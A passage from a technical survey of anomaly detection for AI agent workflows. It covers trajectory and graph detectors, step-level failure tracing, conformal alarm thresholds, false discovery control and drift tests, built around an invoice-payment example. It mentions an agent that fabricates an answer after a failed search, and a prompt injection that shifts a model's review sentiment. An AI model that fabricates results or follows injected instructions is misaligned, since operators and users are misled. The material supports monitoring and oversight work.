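These logs are very regular, however, and simply counting which template usually follows which did nearly as well, with 1,360 false alarms and 739 misses. On a supercomputer's log, where many templates appeared only in certain periods, DeepLog flagged about 40% of normal entries. That fell to under 2% when the researchers updated the network after each false alarm, assuming a user would report them all. A language model that chooses its own next step is probably less predictable than the file system.

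DeepLog would probably also pass the €18,000 payment. It checks the numbers in messages with a separate model for each template, and the network that predicts the next template doesn't receive those numbers. Payment often follows matching, and €18,000 may be an ordinary total, so each could look normal on its own even though the combination is wrong.

### Comparing the steps with the task

Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, compares an AI agent's list of steps with the task that the agent received. One neural network turns the task into 128 numbers, $v$. Another takes in the steps in order and turns them into 128 numbers, $w$, from which a decoder tries to restore the original list. For each task, training minimizes

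$$\max\bigl(0,\ \lVert v-w\rVert-\lVert v-w'\rVert+1\bigr)+0.5\,E$$

where $w'$ represents the steps of some other task and $E$ is the reconstruction error. The first term reaches zero when the task is closer to its own steps than to the other task's by at least 1. The second makes the network learn how steps normally follow one another.

Detection is much better when the steps are processed in order. The average of the steps' embeddings is the same whether the approval comes before or after the payment. Advani measured performance with *F1*, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 1 for a perfect detector. Trajectory Guard had an F1 of 0.92, compared with 0.55 for a one-class SVM on averaged embeddings and 0.53 for an isolation forest.

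That test used 1,000 normal runs and 836 that GPT-5 had altered by inserting one to three unsuitable steps. Precision was 0.94 and recall 0.91, which implies that the detector flagged about 5% of the normal runs. Since GPT-5 only inserted steps, the result is weak evidence of how well the detector catches skipped steps. The insertions also made runs longer, and the detector may have responded to the extra length. Advani trained the network on 5,752 normal runs but chose the threshold using additional GPT-5 anomalies, so the procedure isn't strictly one-class.

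Recall was 0.86 on 3,802 runs from a security benchmark and 0.92 on 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Neither set contains any normal runs, so a detector that flagged everything would have a recall of 1 on both. In the synthetic tests, F1 fell from 0.96 for runs of two to five steps to 0.87 for runs of eleven or more. Advani attributes the drop to representing every run, regardless of length, with 128 numbers.

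The training method may work poorly for a narrow workflow. It treats steps from another task as wrong for this one, but in the invoice workflow, the steps for one invoice are usually right for the next.

### Scoring the run as a graph

A list of steps doesn't record which step used which earlier output. *Skynet* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) keeps this information by turning each run into a directed graph. Each step is a node labelled with who acted, the type of action, the tool used and whether the step succeeded. Arrows represent order in time, delegation, messages and the flow of data. For an €18,000 invoice, a normal graph has arrows from matching to approval and from approval to payment. In the faulty run, an arrow goes directly from matching to payment.

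Two neural networks then turn the graph into lists of numbers. Both pass information along the arrows, so the result for each step also depends on its neighbours. The content network receives the labels, and the structure network receives details of each step's position, such as how many arrows it has, how far it is from the start and end, and which steps come before and after it. Zhang and colleagues keep the networks separate because an attack can combine ordinary actions in a strange arrangement, and an error in the content can leave the arrangement unchanged.

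"Content" here refers narrowly to labels for roles, action types, tools and statuses. These labels would be the same whether the segment recorded €1,530.40 correctly or as 153,040, so the operator would still need to score the record itself separately.

**Training.** The researchers trained the networks on 4,494 benign runs, in which AI agents did household tasks and science experiments in text-based simulations or shopped on a simulated website. For each run they make a harmless copy, for instance by swapping two independent steps or cutting the run short at a valid point. They also make copies that each break one regularity with as small a change as possible:

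- An agent does something outside its role.
- A step takes its input from an unusual source.
- A hand-off between two steps is missing, or there is an extra one.
- A loop of retries goes on for too long.

A missing hand-off is close to the skipped approval. The training loss for each network is

$$L = -\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(h,h^+)/\tau}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(h,h^+)/\tau}+\sum_j e^{\mathrm{sim}(h,h_j)/\tau}}$$

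where $h$ is the list of numbers for the run, $h^+$ is the one for its harmless copy, and the $h_j$ are those for its altered copies and for other benign runs. The function sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences. Take $\tau = 0.1$, a similarity of 0.9 to the harmless copy, and just one altered copy. If the similarity to the altered copy is 0.8, the loss is 0.31. If training pushes it down to 0.3, the loss falls to 0.002.

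The method is somewhere between one-class learning and a trained classifier. It uses no real attacks or failures, and Zhang and colleagues describe it as training on benign runs only, but the altered copies reflect four ideas about what failures look like.

**Scoring.** The researchers join the two lists of numbers into one, $z$, and use k-means clustering to sort the training runs into 150 groups, about 30 runs each on average. If $c_k$ is the centre of group $k$, the anomaly score is the squared distance to the nearest centre:

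$$S = \min_{1\le k\le 150}\lVert z-c_k\rVert^2$$

Several centres allow for several normal ways to do a task. A single centre, like the mean in Mahalanobis distance, could lie between them, and a strange run near that centre would then look normal.

Like nearest-neighbour scores, this method can miss mistakes that are repeated in the training runs. If the workflow skipped the approval in a few dozen of those runs, one of the 150 centres may represent runs without an approval, and a new run that skips it could look normal.

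**Results.** The test used 562 benign runs and 808 anomalous ones from three public benchmarks. Agent-SafetyBench supplied 111 runs from safety tests, AgentErrorBench supplied 200 failures without an attacker, and ATBench supplied 497 runs with a wide mix of attacks and failures. The table compares Skynet's recall with that of three of the six other detectors in the study:

| Detector | Agent-SafetyBench | AgentErrorBench | ATBench | All 808 | False-positive rate |
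|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skynet | 100% | 100% | 82.7% | 89.4% | 0.89% |
| Guardian (models interactions between agents) | 100% | 100% | 18.3% | 49.8% | 0.18% |
| F-GAE (graph autoencoder) | 99.1% | 98.5% | 84.3% | 86.9% | 2.14% |
| GuardAgent (monitors text) | 8.1% | 0% | 16.3% | 11.1% | 0.89% |

The first two benchmarks seem easy, since Guardian detected everything in them with fewer false alarms than Skynet. Skynet's advantage is that it also works on ATBench, where its recall was lowest for the anomalies that most resembled normal runs. The graph autoencoder detected slightly more there, but with over twice the false-positive rate. Its combined figure also looks wrong, because its three results add up to 726 of 808, or 89.9%.

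Skynet's false-positive rate corresponds to 5 of 562 benign runs, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.3% and 2%. The benign and anomalous runs also come from different datasets, which may have made them easier to separate.

To test which parts of the method matter, Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment on the combined set, removing one part at a time. The full method had a recall of 94.8% this time. Replacing the 150 centres with a single one reduced recall to 65.6%. The false-positive rate was 0.71% in both cases.

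Removing the other parts had less effect, with recall at 90.6% without the structure network and 90.7% without the altered copies. These differences are hard to interpret because the full method's recall changed by more than five points between the two experiments on the same data. The evidence is therefore much stronger for using many centres than for separating content from structure.

### Finding the step that went wrong

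A single score for a run of forty steps doesn't show the operator which steps to check. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding them called OAT (One-class Agent Tracing). OAT uses a language model's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers the model computes internally for each token. It averages these over all tokens in a step and compresses the result to 64 numbers, so a run becomes a series of points in a 64-dimensional space, one for each step.

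The method then learns how successful runs move through this space. It draws a smooth curve $X$ through the points, with time $u$ going from 0 at the start of the run to 1 at the end, and computes a second path from it:

$$z(u) = z(0)+\int_0^u f(v,z(v))\,\frac{dX}{dv}\,dv$$

The starting point $z(0)$ depends on the task. The function $f$ is a small neural network that determines how the path responds to each movement of the run. A computer approximates the integral in small increments, each time adding $f$ multiplied by the latest change in $X$. A linear function of $z$ gives the expected point $\hat h_t$ for each step, and the step's anomaly score is its squared distance from the actual point $h_t$:

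$$e_t=\lVert h_t-\hat h_t\rVert^2$$

Training makes these distances small for successful runs. The expected path depends on the run's movements as well as the task, so the same task can have more than one expected path. This matters because some invoices need an approval and others don't. But it also makes $\hat h_t$ depend partly on the step that the method is scoring, so $\hat h_t$ is closer to an autoencoder's reconstruction than to a forecast.

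In one of the paper's examples, an agent had to find the oldest hospital in the United States and nearby charging stations for electric cars. A Wikipedia search failed at step 6, and at step 7 the agent made up an answer. At step 8 it searched for charging stations near the wrong hospital, and that search worked. OAT located the error, giving step 7 a very high score and the final, wrong answer a more moderate one.

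Yeh and colleagues collected 103 successful runs on a tool-use benchmark, MCP-Atlas, and trained OAT on about 80% of them. They then marked by hand which steps had contributed to the failure in 88 failed runs. These had seven steps on average, of which one or two were wrong. The following are averages over the failed runs:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, given the run in a prompt | 0.217 | 0.183 | 0.181 | 0.515 |
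| GPT-4o, given the run in a prompt | 0.233 | 0.210 | 0.212 | 0.509 |
| One-class SVM, each step separately | 0.311 | 0.695 | 0.411 | 0.569 |
| Isolation forest, each step separately | 0.314 | 0.691 | 0.411 | 0.589 |
| OAT | 0.443 | 0.484 | 0.435 | 0.629 |

OAT's F1 is more than 0.2 above that of either prompted model, though this is less impressive given that flagging every step of every run would give an F1 of roughly 0.35. The one-class SVM and the isolation forest are a more informative comparison because they score each step without considering the others. OAT's F1 is only 0.024 higher than theirs. Its precision and AUROC are also better, so modelling the path seems to help somewhat, but most of the gain over prompting does not require it.

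On Who&When, a set of 184 failed multi-agent runs with one marked error each, OAT reached an F1 of 0.225 when it flagged the three highest-scoring steps, compared with 0.152 for GPT-5. Of the steps OAT flagged, 15.0% were the marked errors, while a step picked at random would be right 13.7% of the time. Its AUROC of 0.758, against GPT-5's 0.584, suggests that it ranked the steps better than these results imply. Before the test, the researchers used the unlabelled test runs to adjust the new hidden states to match the statistics of the old ones.

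OAT took 7 milliseconds per run on MCP-Atlas, compared with 4.2 seconds for GPT-4o and 40 seconds for GPT-5, and the paper gives an overall speed-up of 200 to 5,000 times. These figures assume that the hidden states are already available from when the agent ran. Computing them afterwards takes about a second on two high-end graphics processors, which reduces the speed-up to between 4 and 35 times. An operator whose provider doesn't release hidden states would have to compute them with another model, which made the results only slightly worse in the paper's tests.

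OAT was tested only on runs already known to have failed, so its results don't show how well it would separate bad runs from good ones. Its threshold flags 20% of the steps in held-out successful runs. With seven steps per run, and assuming the steps are independent, about four in five successful runs would have at least one flagged step. That many false alarms may be acceptable when debugging a known failure, but they would make OAT useless for monitoring every run.

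### During the run or after it

An audit model that scores only finished runs has the most information. An approval that hasn't appeared by then is certainly missing, but the workflow has already scheduled the payment. Scoring after each step can prevent this if the operator holds the payment until the score is available. *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) goes further and returns the agent to the point before its first error, though its detector trains on labelled anomalies.

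More scores per run also mean more opportunities for false alarms. If each of the four invoice steps has a false-positive rate of 1%, and false alarms are independent, the share of normal runs with at least one is

$$1-0.99^4 \approx 3.9\%$$

At 10,000 runs a day, that is about 390 runs instead of 100. To stay at 100, the operator would have to lower the rate per step to about 0.25%, which would make real errors harder to detect.

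Skynet can score a finished run, which takes 0.08 seconds on average, or rescore an unfinished one after a new step, which takes 0.005 to 0.1 seconds. The harmless copies used in training include runs cut short, which should keep it from flagging a run merely because it hasn't finished. The same training probably makes it less sensitive to a run that really does stop too early, for example when the workflow never pays an invoice. Zhang and colleagues don't report recall for unfinished runs, so it isn't clear how soon Skynet would detect an error.

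OAT, as the paper describes it, needs the finished run because it places each step in time by dividing the step's number by the total number of steps, and because the curve through the points depends on later steps as well as earlier ones. An operator could adapt it to unfinished runs, but the published results might not apply.

Step-by-step scoring can also catch errors that don't affect the result. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) had groups of AI agents solve escape-room puzzles in which the right outcome of every action was known. Depending on the language model, between 7.7% and 30.4% of the failed actions occurred in puzzles that the agents still solved. The study also tested 25 detection methods and found that errors that led to others were among the hardest to detect. Step-by-step scoring may therefore miss the original error and raise an alarm only when its consequences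 appear.

Errors that don't change the result are also a problem for training, because OAT treats every successful run as normal, errors included. If the €18,000 invoice was genuine, the right supplier received the right amount, so a baseline built from successful runs would include the skipped approval.

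## How is the alarm threshold set, and what does it guarantee?

The simplest threshold is the 99th percentile of past normal scores. In the invoice example, this threshold gives roughly 100 false alarms a day if new normal outputs are like the old ones.

The percentile has to come from the calibration set because the audit model fits its training data better than new data. The nearest-neighbour score is an extreme case. The closest stored record to any training record is that record itself, at a distance of zero, so with $k = 1$ the threshold would be 0 and the system would flag nearly every new record. The problem is milder for a fine-tuned language model, which tends to give its training records higher probabilities than equally normal new ones. A threshold based on training scores would therefore be too low and would flag more than 1% of normal outputs.

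The scoring rule also has to stay fixed between calibration and use. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) warn in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* that several common detectors fail this condition because they don't score new data with a fixed function after training.

### The conformal p-value

Even with a separate calibration set, the percentile rule can miss its target false-positive rate. Suppose there are 100 calibration scores and the target is 1%. The rule sets the threshold at the second-highest score, because only one score exceeds it. A new normal output is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined ranking, and it exceeds the threshold if it comes first or second. The false-positive rate is therefore 2/101, almost twice the target.

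The *conformal p-value* corrects this. For a new output with score $s$ and calibration scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, it is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n+1}$$

The extra 1 counts the new output itself. The system flags the output when $p \le \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the target false-positive rate.

The proof needs only *exchangeability*, the assumption that the calibration outputs and a new normal output could be reordered without changing their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy it. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $n+1$, and if there are no ties, $p$ is that rank divided by $n+1$. Hence

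$$P(p \le \alpha) = \frac{\lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

With 100 calibration scores, the system flags a new output only if it scores higher than all of them, which a normal output does with probability 1/101. Ties raise the p-value, so they can only make false alarms rarer. With the operator's 20,000 calibration scores, the correction hardly matters, since the percentile rule would already give a false-alarm rate of 1.005%.

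The bound holds however the audit model computes the score. An audit model that gave every record a random number would satisfy it, and would flag 1% of the bad records along with 1% of the normal ones. A p-value of 0.01 therefore does not mean the record has a 1% chance of being fine. "Normal" here means drawn from the same distribution as the calibration outputs, which includes habitual errors such as the missing early-payment discount.

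### The rate of one deployed detector

The 1% bound is an average over all the calibration sets that the operator might have collected. In practice there is only one, and if its scores happen to be low, the threshold will be too low every day until the operator recalibrates. If there are no ties, the false-positive rate $R$ of one deployed detector follows a Beta distribution:

$$R \sim \mathrm{Beta}(\ell,\ n+1-\ell), \qquad \ell = \lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor$$

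Only the ranks of the scores matter, so we can treat the normal scores as uniform between 0 and 1. The threshold is then the $\ell$-th highest of $n$ uniform numbers, and its distance from 1 has this distribution. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) relates the result to the tolerance regions that statisticians studied in the 1940s. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that ties can only improve the guarantee.

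With $n = 1{,}000$ calibration records and a target of 1%, the false-alarm rate follows a Beta(10, 991) distribution, with a mean of 1.0% and a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. Nine out of ten such detectors would have a rate between about 0.5% and 1.6%, so an operator who expects 100 false alarms a day could get 150. With 20,000 calibration records, the standard deviation falls to 0.07 points.

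In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) offer a stronger guarantee. They raise the p-values so that, with a confidence the operator chooses, the false-positive rate of the particular detector deployed stays within the target. At 90% confidence and with 1,000 calibration outputs, one version of their correction raises the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046, and a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038. By their formula, the system could flag an output at the 1% level only if at most three calibration scores, instead of nine, were as high as the output's score. The average false-positive rate would then be about 0.4%, and recall would also fall.

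The correction is this large because it covers every threshold at once, so the operator can choose the threshold after looking at the calibration scores. An operator who settles on a 1% false-alarm rate beforehand can use the Beta distribution directly. Flagging a record only when at most five calibration scores are as high as its own then gives 93% confidence that the rate is below 1%. With 20,000 calibration records, only a small safety margin is needed, since a detector set to flag about 0.9% of normal records on average has roughly a 90% chance of staying below 1%.

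### Flagging many outputs at once

A bound on the false-positive rate limits how many normal outputs the system flags, but the clerk may care more about what share of the alarms are false. The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of flagged outputs that are normal. The *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* keeps it below a target $\alpha$ for a batch of $m$ outputs. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

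$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k\alpha}{m}$$

and flags the $k$ outputs with the smallest p-values.

To see why, suppose the system flags every output with a p-value of at most $t$. It should then flag at most $mt$ normal outputs on average. If it flags $k$ outputs in total, the share of false alarms is about $mt/k$, which is at most $\alpha$ when $t \le k\alpha/m$. The threshold therefore rises with the number of suspicious outputs in the batch.

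With 10,000 records and a target of 10%, the procedure can flag sixty records only if their p-values are all at most 0.0006, and a single record only if its p-value is at most 0.00001. A conformal p-value can't be smaller than $1/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of calibration outputs, so flagging a single record requires at least 99,999 calibration outputs. With the operator's 20,000, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.00005, and the procedure flags nothing unless at least five records reach it. Four absurd payment records among 9,996 ordinary ones would therefore raise no alarm.

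Mary and Roquain (2021), in *Semi-supervised multiple testing*, turn this into a rule of thumb. The calibration set should have about $m/(\alpha k)$ outputs, where $k$ is the number of anomalies that the procedure could detect if it knew the distribution of normal scores exactly. That is 100,000 outputs for one detectable anomaly and about 1,700 for sixty. They also prove that if the calibration set is much smaller than the batch, no method that works from the same data can always control the false discovery rate and still detect nearly as much as one that knows the normal distribution.

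All the p-values in a batch depend on the same calibration set, so an unlucky set can make them all too small. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure still controls the false discovery rate on average. But Fisher's method, which combines many p-values to test whether a batch contains any anomalies, raises too many false alarms. For a large batch three times the size of the calibration set, its false-alarm rate is 20.5% instead of the nominal 5%.

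Bates and colleagues also measured what their stronger guarantee costs. They ran an isolation forest on seven public datasets, with up to 2,000 calibration points and a target false discovery rate of 20%. Anomalies made up 10% of each test set, a far higher base rate than most operators would have. The table gives four of the datasets. The "unlucky" columns show the 90th percentile of the false discovery rate over repeated splits of the data, and the recall columns are averages:

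| Dataset | Unlucky rate, plain | Unlucky rate, corrected | Recall, plain | Recall, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 22.8% | 19.8% | 98.1% | 98.0% |
| Credit card | 22.8% | 20.2% | 67.9% | 61.1% |
| Digits | 26.6% | 17.3% | 41.7% | 9.6% |
| Mammography | 28.6% | 17.0% | 17.6% | 5.9% |

The correction barely reduces recall when the anomalies are easy to detect, but loses most of it when they are hard to detect. A wrong digit in a payment record is probably more like the hard cases.

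The procedure also needs the whole batch before it can flag anything, so the operator would have to hold each payment until the end of the day. Online versions decide on each output as it arrives, but Hennhöfer and colleagues note that these versions are more conservative because they can't use later p-values. *Breakpoint based online anomaly detection* (2024) applies an adjusted procedure to a moving window. Under its formula, for a window of 100 outputs, a base rate of 1% and a target of 10%, about 1,900 calibration outputs would be enough to flag a single output. But the formula requires the base rate, which the operator rarely knows.

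*Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* (2021) tested two methods that gradually discount old decisions. Both methods kept the discounted error rate under control and still detected a substantial share of anomalies as anomalies became rarer. The simulations took p-values from the true normal distribution, so they don't show the effect of a limited calibration set.

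An operator with little data can use the same records for both training and calibration. In cross-validation, the operator trains several audit models and scores each record with one that didn't train on it, which makes the guarantee approximate. *Full conformal novelty detection* (Lee, Popov and Ren, 2026) describes a method that uses all the data for both purposes and keeps an exact bound on the false discovery rate. One of its two recommended versions trains a separate scorer for every new output, which would be impractical for 10,000 records a day if the scorer is a language model.

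### ConformalGuard

*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) tested conformal thresholds on language models that classify emails. The corpus had 39,935 public emails. The calibration set had 2,000 legitimate emails, and the test set had 3,911 legitimate emails and 4,080 phishing or spam emails.

They compared three scorers. One was BERT, a small language model that they fine-tuned on labelled emails. The others were Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, which received each email in a prompt and returned a probability of phishing. The researchers froze each scorer, computed p-values from the calibration emails and flagged at a target of 1%. For comparison, they also chose an ordinary threshold on a separate validation set:

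| Scorer | Distinct scores | False-positive rate, ordinary | False-positive rate, conformal | Recall, ordinary | Recall, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

The conformal threshold met the target for all three, but recall fell from 0.938 to 0.875 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.887 to 0.564 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o gave only ten different scores, such as 0.1, 0.2 and 0.95, so moving the threshold from one score to the next can raise the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 1.5%. A system that must stay below 1% has to use the stricter threshold, which loses about a third of the detections.

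Bista and colleagues also tried temperature scaling and isotonic regression, two common ways of recalibrating probabilities. Neither changed the decisions for either prompted model, because both methods relabel the ten or eleven scores without separating emails that share one. Finer scores did improve recall. When the researchers ran GPT-4o with some randomness, averaging three runs raised recall from 28.5% for a single run to 73.2%, both at a false-positive rate of about 0.5%. Breaking ties at random raised recall to 80.0%, but 17.2% of decisions then depended on the random number, which would be hard to explain to a clerk.

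The comparison may overstate the conformal method's advantage. The validation set had 1,705 legitimate emails, so a threshold with an actual false-positive rate of 4% should have flagged about 68 of them, four times the permitted number. The ordinary rule probably put a block of tied scores on the wrong side of the threshold. An ordinary threshold that handled ties carefully might have performed as well as the conformal one.

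These models are classifiers, and BERT was trained on labelled phishing examples, which an operator using one-class learning doesn't have. The lesson still applies because calibration uses only the scores of normal examples, regardless of how they were produced. An audit model's scores can also be coarse. For example, the share of a record's numbers that also appear on the invoice takes few values, as does a bank-account score based on counts. A prompted judge would probably have the same problem as GPT-4o.

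Bista and colleagues also varied the size of the calibration set for BERT. The false-positive rate averaged 0.6% at every size, but its standard deviation was 0.6 percentage points with 100 emails and 0.2 with 1,000. They recommend using at least 1,000 emails. All the calibration sets came from the same 2,000 emails, so the true variation is probably somewhat larger.

### What breaks the guarantee

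Exchangeability fails under drift, when new normal outputs no longer come from the distribution that produced the calibration set. If the two distributions differ by a total variation distance of $\varepsilon$ (the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event), the false-positive rate can rise to $\alpha + \varepsilon$. For example, if 3% of today's invoices use a layout that didn't exist during calibration, the bound rises from 1% to 4%, or from 100 false alarms a day to 400. When Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT on legitimate emails from one collection and tested it on legitimate emails from another, the false-positive rate was 2.1% instead of 1%.

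The most direct repair is to recalibrate on recent normal outputs, which is necessary after a change to the segment's model or prompt, or to the audit model. If only the mix of inputs has changed, the operator can reweight the old scores instead. For example, if yen invoices rise from 2% to 10% of the total, each yen record in the calibration set counts five times and each euro record 0.92 times. Reweighting works only if the segment handles each kind of invoice as before, and it can't help with a kind that the calibration set lacks. The operator usually has to estimate the weights, which makes the guarantee approximate. Hennhöfer and colleagues note that the proof for the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure doesn't cover weighted p-values, although special procedures exist for them. Bad outputs in the calibration set are a separate problem and tend to raise the threshold.

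**Dependent outputs.** If a supplier sends 100 nearly identical invoices in a batch, their records will have nearly identical scores. A calibration set of 200 such batches has 20,000 records but may be little more informative than 200 independent records. With 200 independent records, the standard deviation of the false-positive rate would be 0.7 percentage points, compared with 0.07 for 20,000.

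It can help to calibrate on larger units, such as whole runs. The operator of an invoice workflow can take the highest step score from each past run, compute p-values from those scores, and apply one 1% threshold per run instead of one per step. If whole runs are exchangeable, the system will flag at most 1% of normal runs on average, however the steps within a run depend on one another. The step scores should be on a common scale, or the same step will usually produce the highest score.

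A single output can also have several dependent scores, for example for its length, its fields and its note. The system can combine three p-values by multiplying the smallest by three, which gives a valid p-value however the scores depend on one another. If the smallest is 0.003, the combined value is 0.009, and the system flags the output at the 1% level. Gupta, Kaur and colleagues (2025), in *Polysemantic Dropout*, merged p-values from three layers in each of two medical language models to detect questions outside the models' specialties. For one model, the false-alarm rate stayed within the bound at every threshold tested, up to 50%. For the other, it exceeded the bound at some of the higher thresholds, which the researchers attribute to their calibration data.

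An overall false-alarm rate of 1% can include rates that vary widely between groups of inputs. For example, if the system flags 0.5% of normal euro invoices and 25.5% of normal yen invoices, and 2% of normal invoices are in yen and the rest in euros, the overall rate is 1%. No method can guarantee the rate for each individual input without further assumptions, but *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows that approximate guarantees for groups are possible.

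The simplest fix is to set a separate threshold for each group, but each group then needs enough calibration data. The operator's 20,000 records include about 400 in yen, so the false-alarm rate for yen would have a standard deviation of about 0.5 percentage points around its 1% target. A currency with fewer than 99 calibration records could never trigger an alarm at the 1% level, because its smallest possible p-value would be above 0.01.

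Some groups are harder to identify than currencies. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (Wang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) trains a classifier to estimate which group an input belongs to, then uses those estimates to weight each group's calibration scores. The guarantee depends on how accurate the estimates are. In tests on image classifiers and language models, the method stayed closer to its target than a single threshold did when the mix of groups changed.

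### No bound on missed outputs

None of these guarantees, including the stronger one from Bates and colleagues, limits how many bad outputs the system misses. Bista and colleagues could reject GPT-4o as a scorer at the 1% level because they had 4,080 labelled phishing and spam emails to measure its recall. An operator with only normal outputs would have seen a false-positive rate of 0.1%, well below the target, and would not have known that the scorer missed 44% of the bad emails.

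Bounding recall in the same way would require a calibration set of bad outputs exchangeable with future bad ones. Wang and colleagues set thresholds for a target recall on hallucinations (false statements by a language model), using answers already labelled right or wrong. As the mix of questions changed, recall varied widely with an ordinary threshold but stayed close to the target with their weighted version. A bound on recall would still cover only errors like those in the labelled set.

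## How are shifts detected that no single output reveals?

Some failures change only how often an ordinary output occurs. Suppose the invoice segment refuses about 1% of invoices, mostly blurred scans, and passes them to a clerk. Then the provider updates the language model, and the refusal rate rises to 2%. Each refusal looks like the hundred that arrive on any normal day, so a score for single outputs can't detect the change. To detect it, the operator has to compare many recent outputs with many from the baseline.

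Providers can cause drift without noticing it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a bug in Anthropic's serving software that went undetected for weeks. The bug stopped the system from picking the most likely tokens, and the model sometimes answered English prompts with Thai or Chinese characters.

Rerunning an old invoice and checking for an identical record does not reliably detect a shift, because small numerical differences between runs can change the text even when the model always picks its most probable token. In one experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, 1,000 runs of one prompt under that setting produced 80 different outputs.

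### Comparing one feature

The *two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test* compares the distributions of a single number, such as the length of the note to the clerk. Let $F_1(x)$ be the share of baseline notes with at most $x$ words, and $F_2(x)$ the same share for recent notes. The test uses the largest gap between them:

$$D = \max_x |F_1(x) - F_2(x)|$$

If 40% of baseline notes and 46% of recent ones have at most 12 words, and the gap is smaller at every other length, $D$ is 0.06. With $n$ outputs in each sample, $D$ is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about $1.36\sqrt{2/n}$, which is 0.04 for $n = 2{,}300$. The test can detect changes in spread as well as in the mean.

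In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) used this test to find a shift that was hard to notice in any single text. They had Meta's Llama 3 70B write 3,000 fictional book reviews, then repeated this with an extra instruction to ignore the statement that it was the darkest and saddest language model ever. The reviews still looked ordinary, but the average sentiment score, on a scale from −1 to 1, fell from 0.58 to 0.42 ($p \approx 5 \times 10^{-26}$). A line about being the brightest and happiest model also lowered the average, to 0.48. The test can therefore establish that something changed, but the direction of the change may be a poor clue to the cause.

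Small shifts need far more data. To detect a change in a share from $p_1$ to $p_2$, each sample needs about

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

outputs. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate to 5%. The 0.84 sets the *power*, the chance of detecting a real change, to 80%. For a rise in refusals from 1% to 2%, this gives about 2,300 outputs in each sample. The invoice segment produces that many in under six hours, but a segment with 100 outputs a day would need more than three weeks. A rise from 1% to 1.1% takes about 163,000 in each sample. If the baseline is long enough for the operator to treat the normal rate as known, the recent sample can be smaller, about 1,000 for the rise to 2%.

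For an operator who knows that refusals matter, counting them is more efficient than the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which checks for a gap anywhere in the distribution. If 1% of outputs move, the true gap is at most 0.01, and a gap of that size is significant only with about 37,000 outputs in each sample.

Dima and colleagues measured how small a shift can be detected, using mixtures of texts from two OpenAI models. They compared collections that differed slightly in the share from each model, such as 20% and 22% from the newer one. Word count was the most sensitive feature. With 11,000 texts per collection, it distinguished 97% of pairs whose shares differed by three percentage points, but none that differed by two. With 22,000 texts per collection, it distinguished 84% of pairs that differed by two points, but none that differed by one.

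These results are suspiciously clean. At a difference of one point, none of the eleven features separated any pair of collections, although a 5% test on independent samples should reject about one pair in twenty by chance. The collections probably shared most of their texts, which would remove much of the random variation that an operator faces.

### Comparing whole outputs

*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares whole outputs through a *kernel* $k(z,z')$, which measures how similar two outputs are. If the baseline distribution $P$ and the recent distribution $Q$ are the same, outputs are on average as similar across the two samples as within them. The squared MMD measures the departure from this:

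$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}_{z,z'\sim P}[k(z,z')] + \mathbb{E}_{z,z'\sim Q}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P,\,z'\sim Q}[k(z,z')]$$

Suppose the segment chooses between two standard notes for late invoices, and it used the longer one 90% of the time in the baseline but 70% of the time recently. Two randomly chosen baseline notes are identical with probability 0.82, two recent notes with probability 0.58, and a baseline note and a recent note with probability 0.66. With a kernel that is 1 for identical notes and 0 otherwise, the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is 0.82 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.66 = 0.08.

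That kernel can detect any difference with enough data, but long texts rarely repeat word for word, so in a small sample there may be no matches at all. At the other extreme, a kernel that only checks whether an answer is correct misses every change that leaves accuracy the same. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, had the best results with a kernel based on Hamming distance, which counts the positions where two texts have the same token:

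$$k(y,y') = \sum_i \mathbf{1}\{y_i = y'_i\}$$

The kernel that compares texts position by position cannot detect every possible difference, but it needed the fewest samples. One extra word near the start shifts everything after it, so nearly identical texts may match at almost no positions. For payment records, the operator could avoid this by comparing each field separately. For notes, the operator could use a kernel on embeddings instead, though it would probably be as weak as other embedding methods at telling "approve" from "reject".

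A *permutation test* then checks whether the MMD is larger than chance would produce. The operator pools the two samples, randomly splits the pool into groups of the original sizes, and recomputes the MMD. If 12 of 999 random splits give a value at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 13/1,000, or 0.013. As with the conformal p-value, the reasoning is that the real split is statistically equivalent to a random one if nothing has changed and the outputs are exchangeable.

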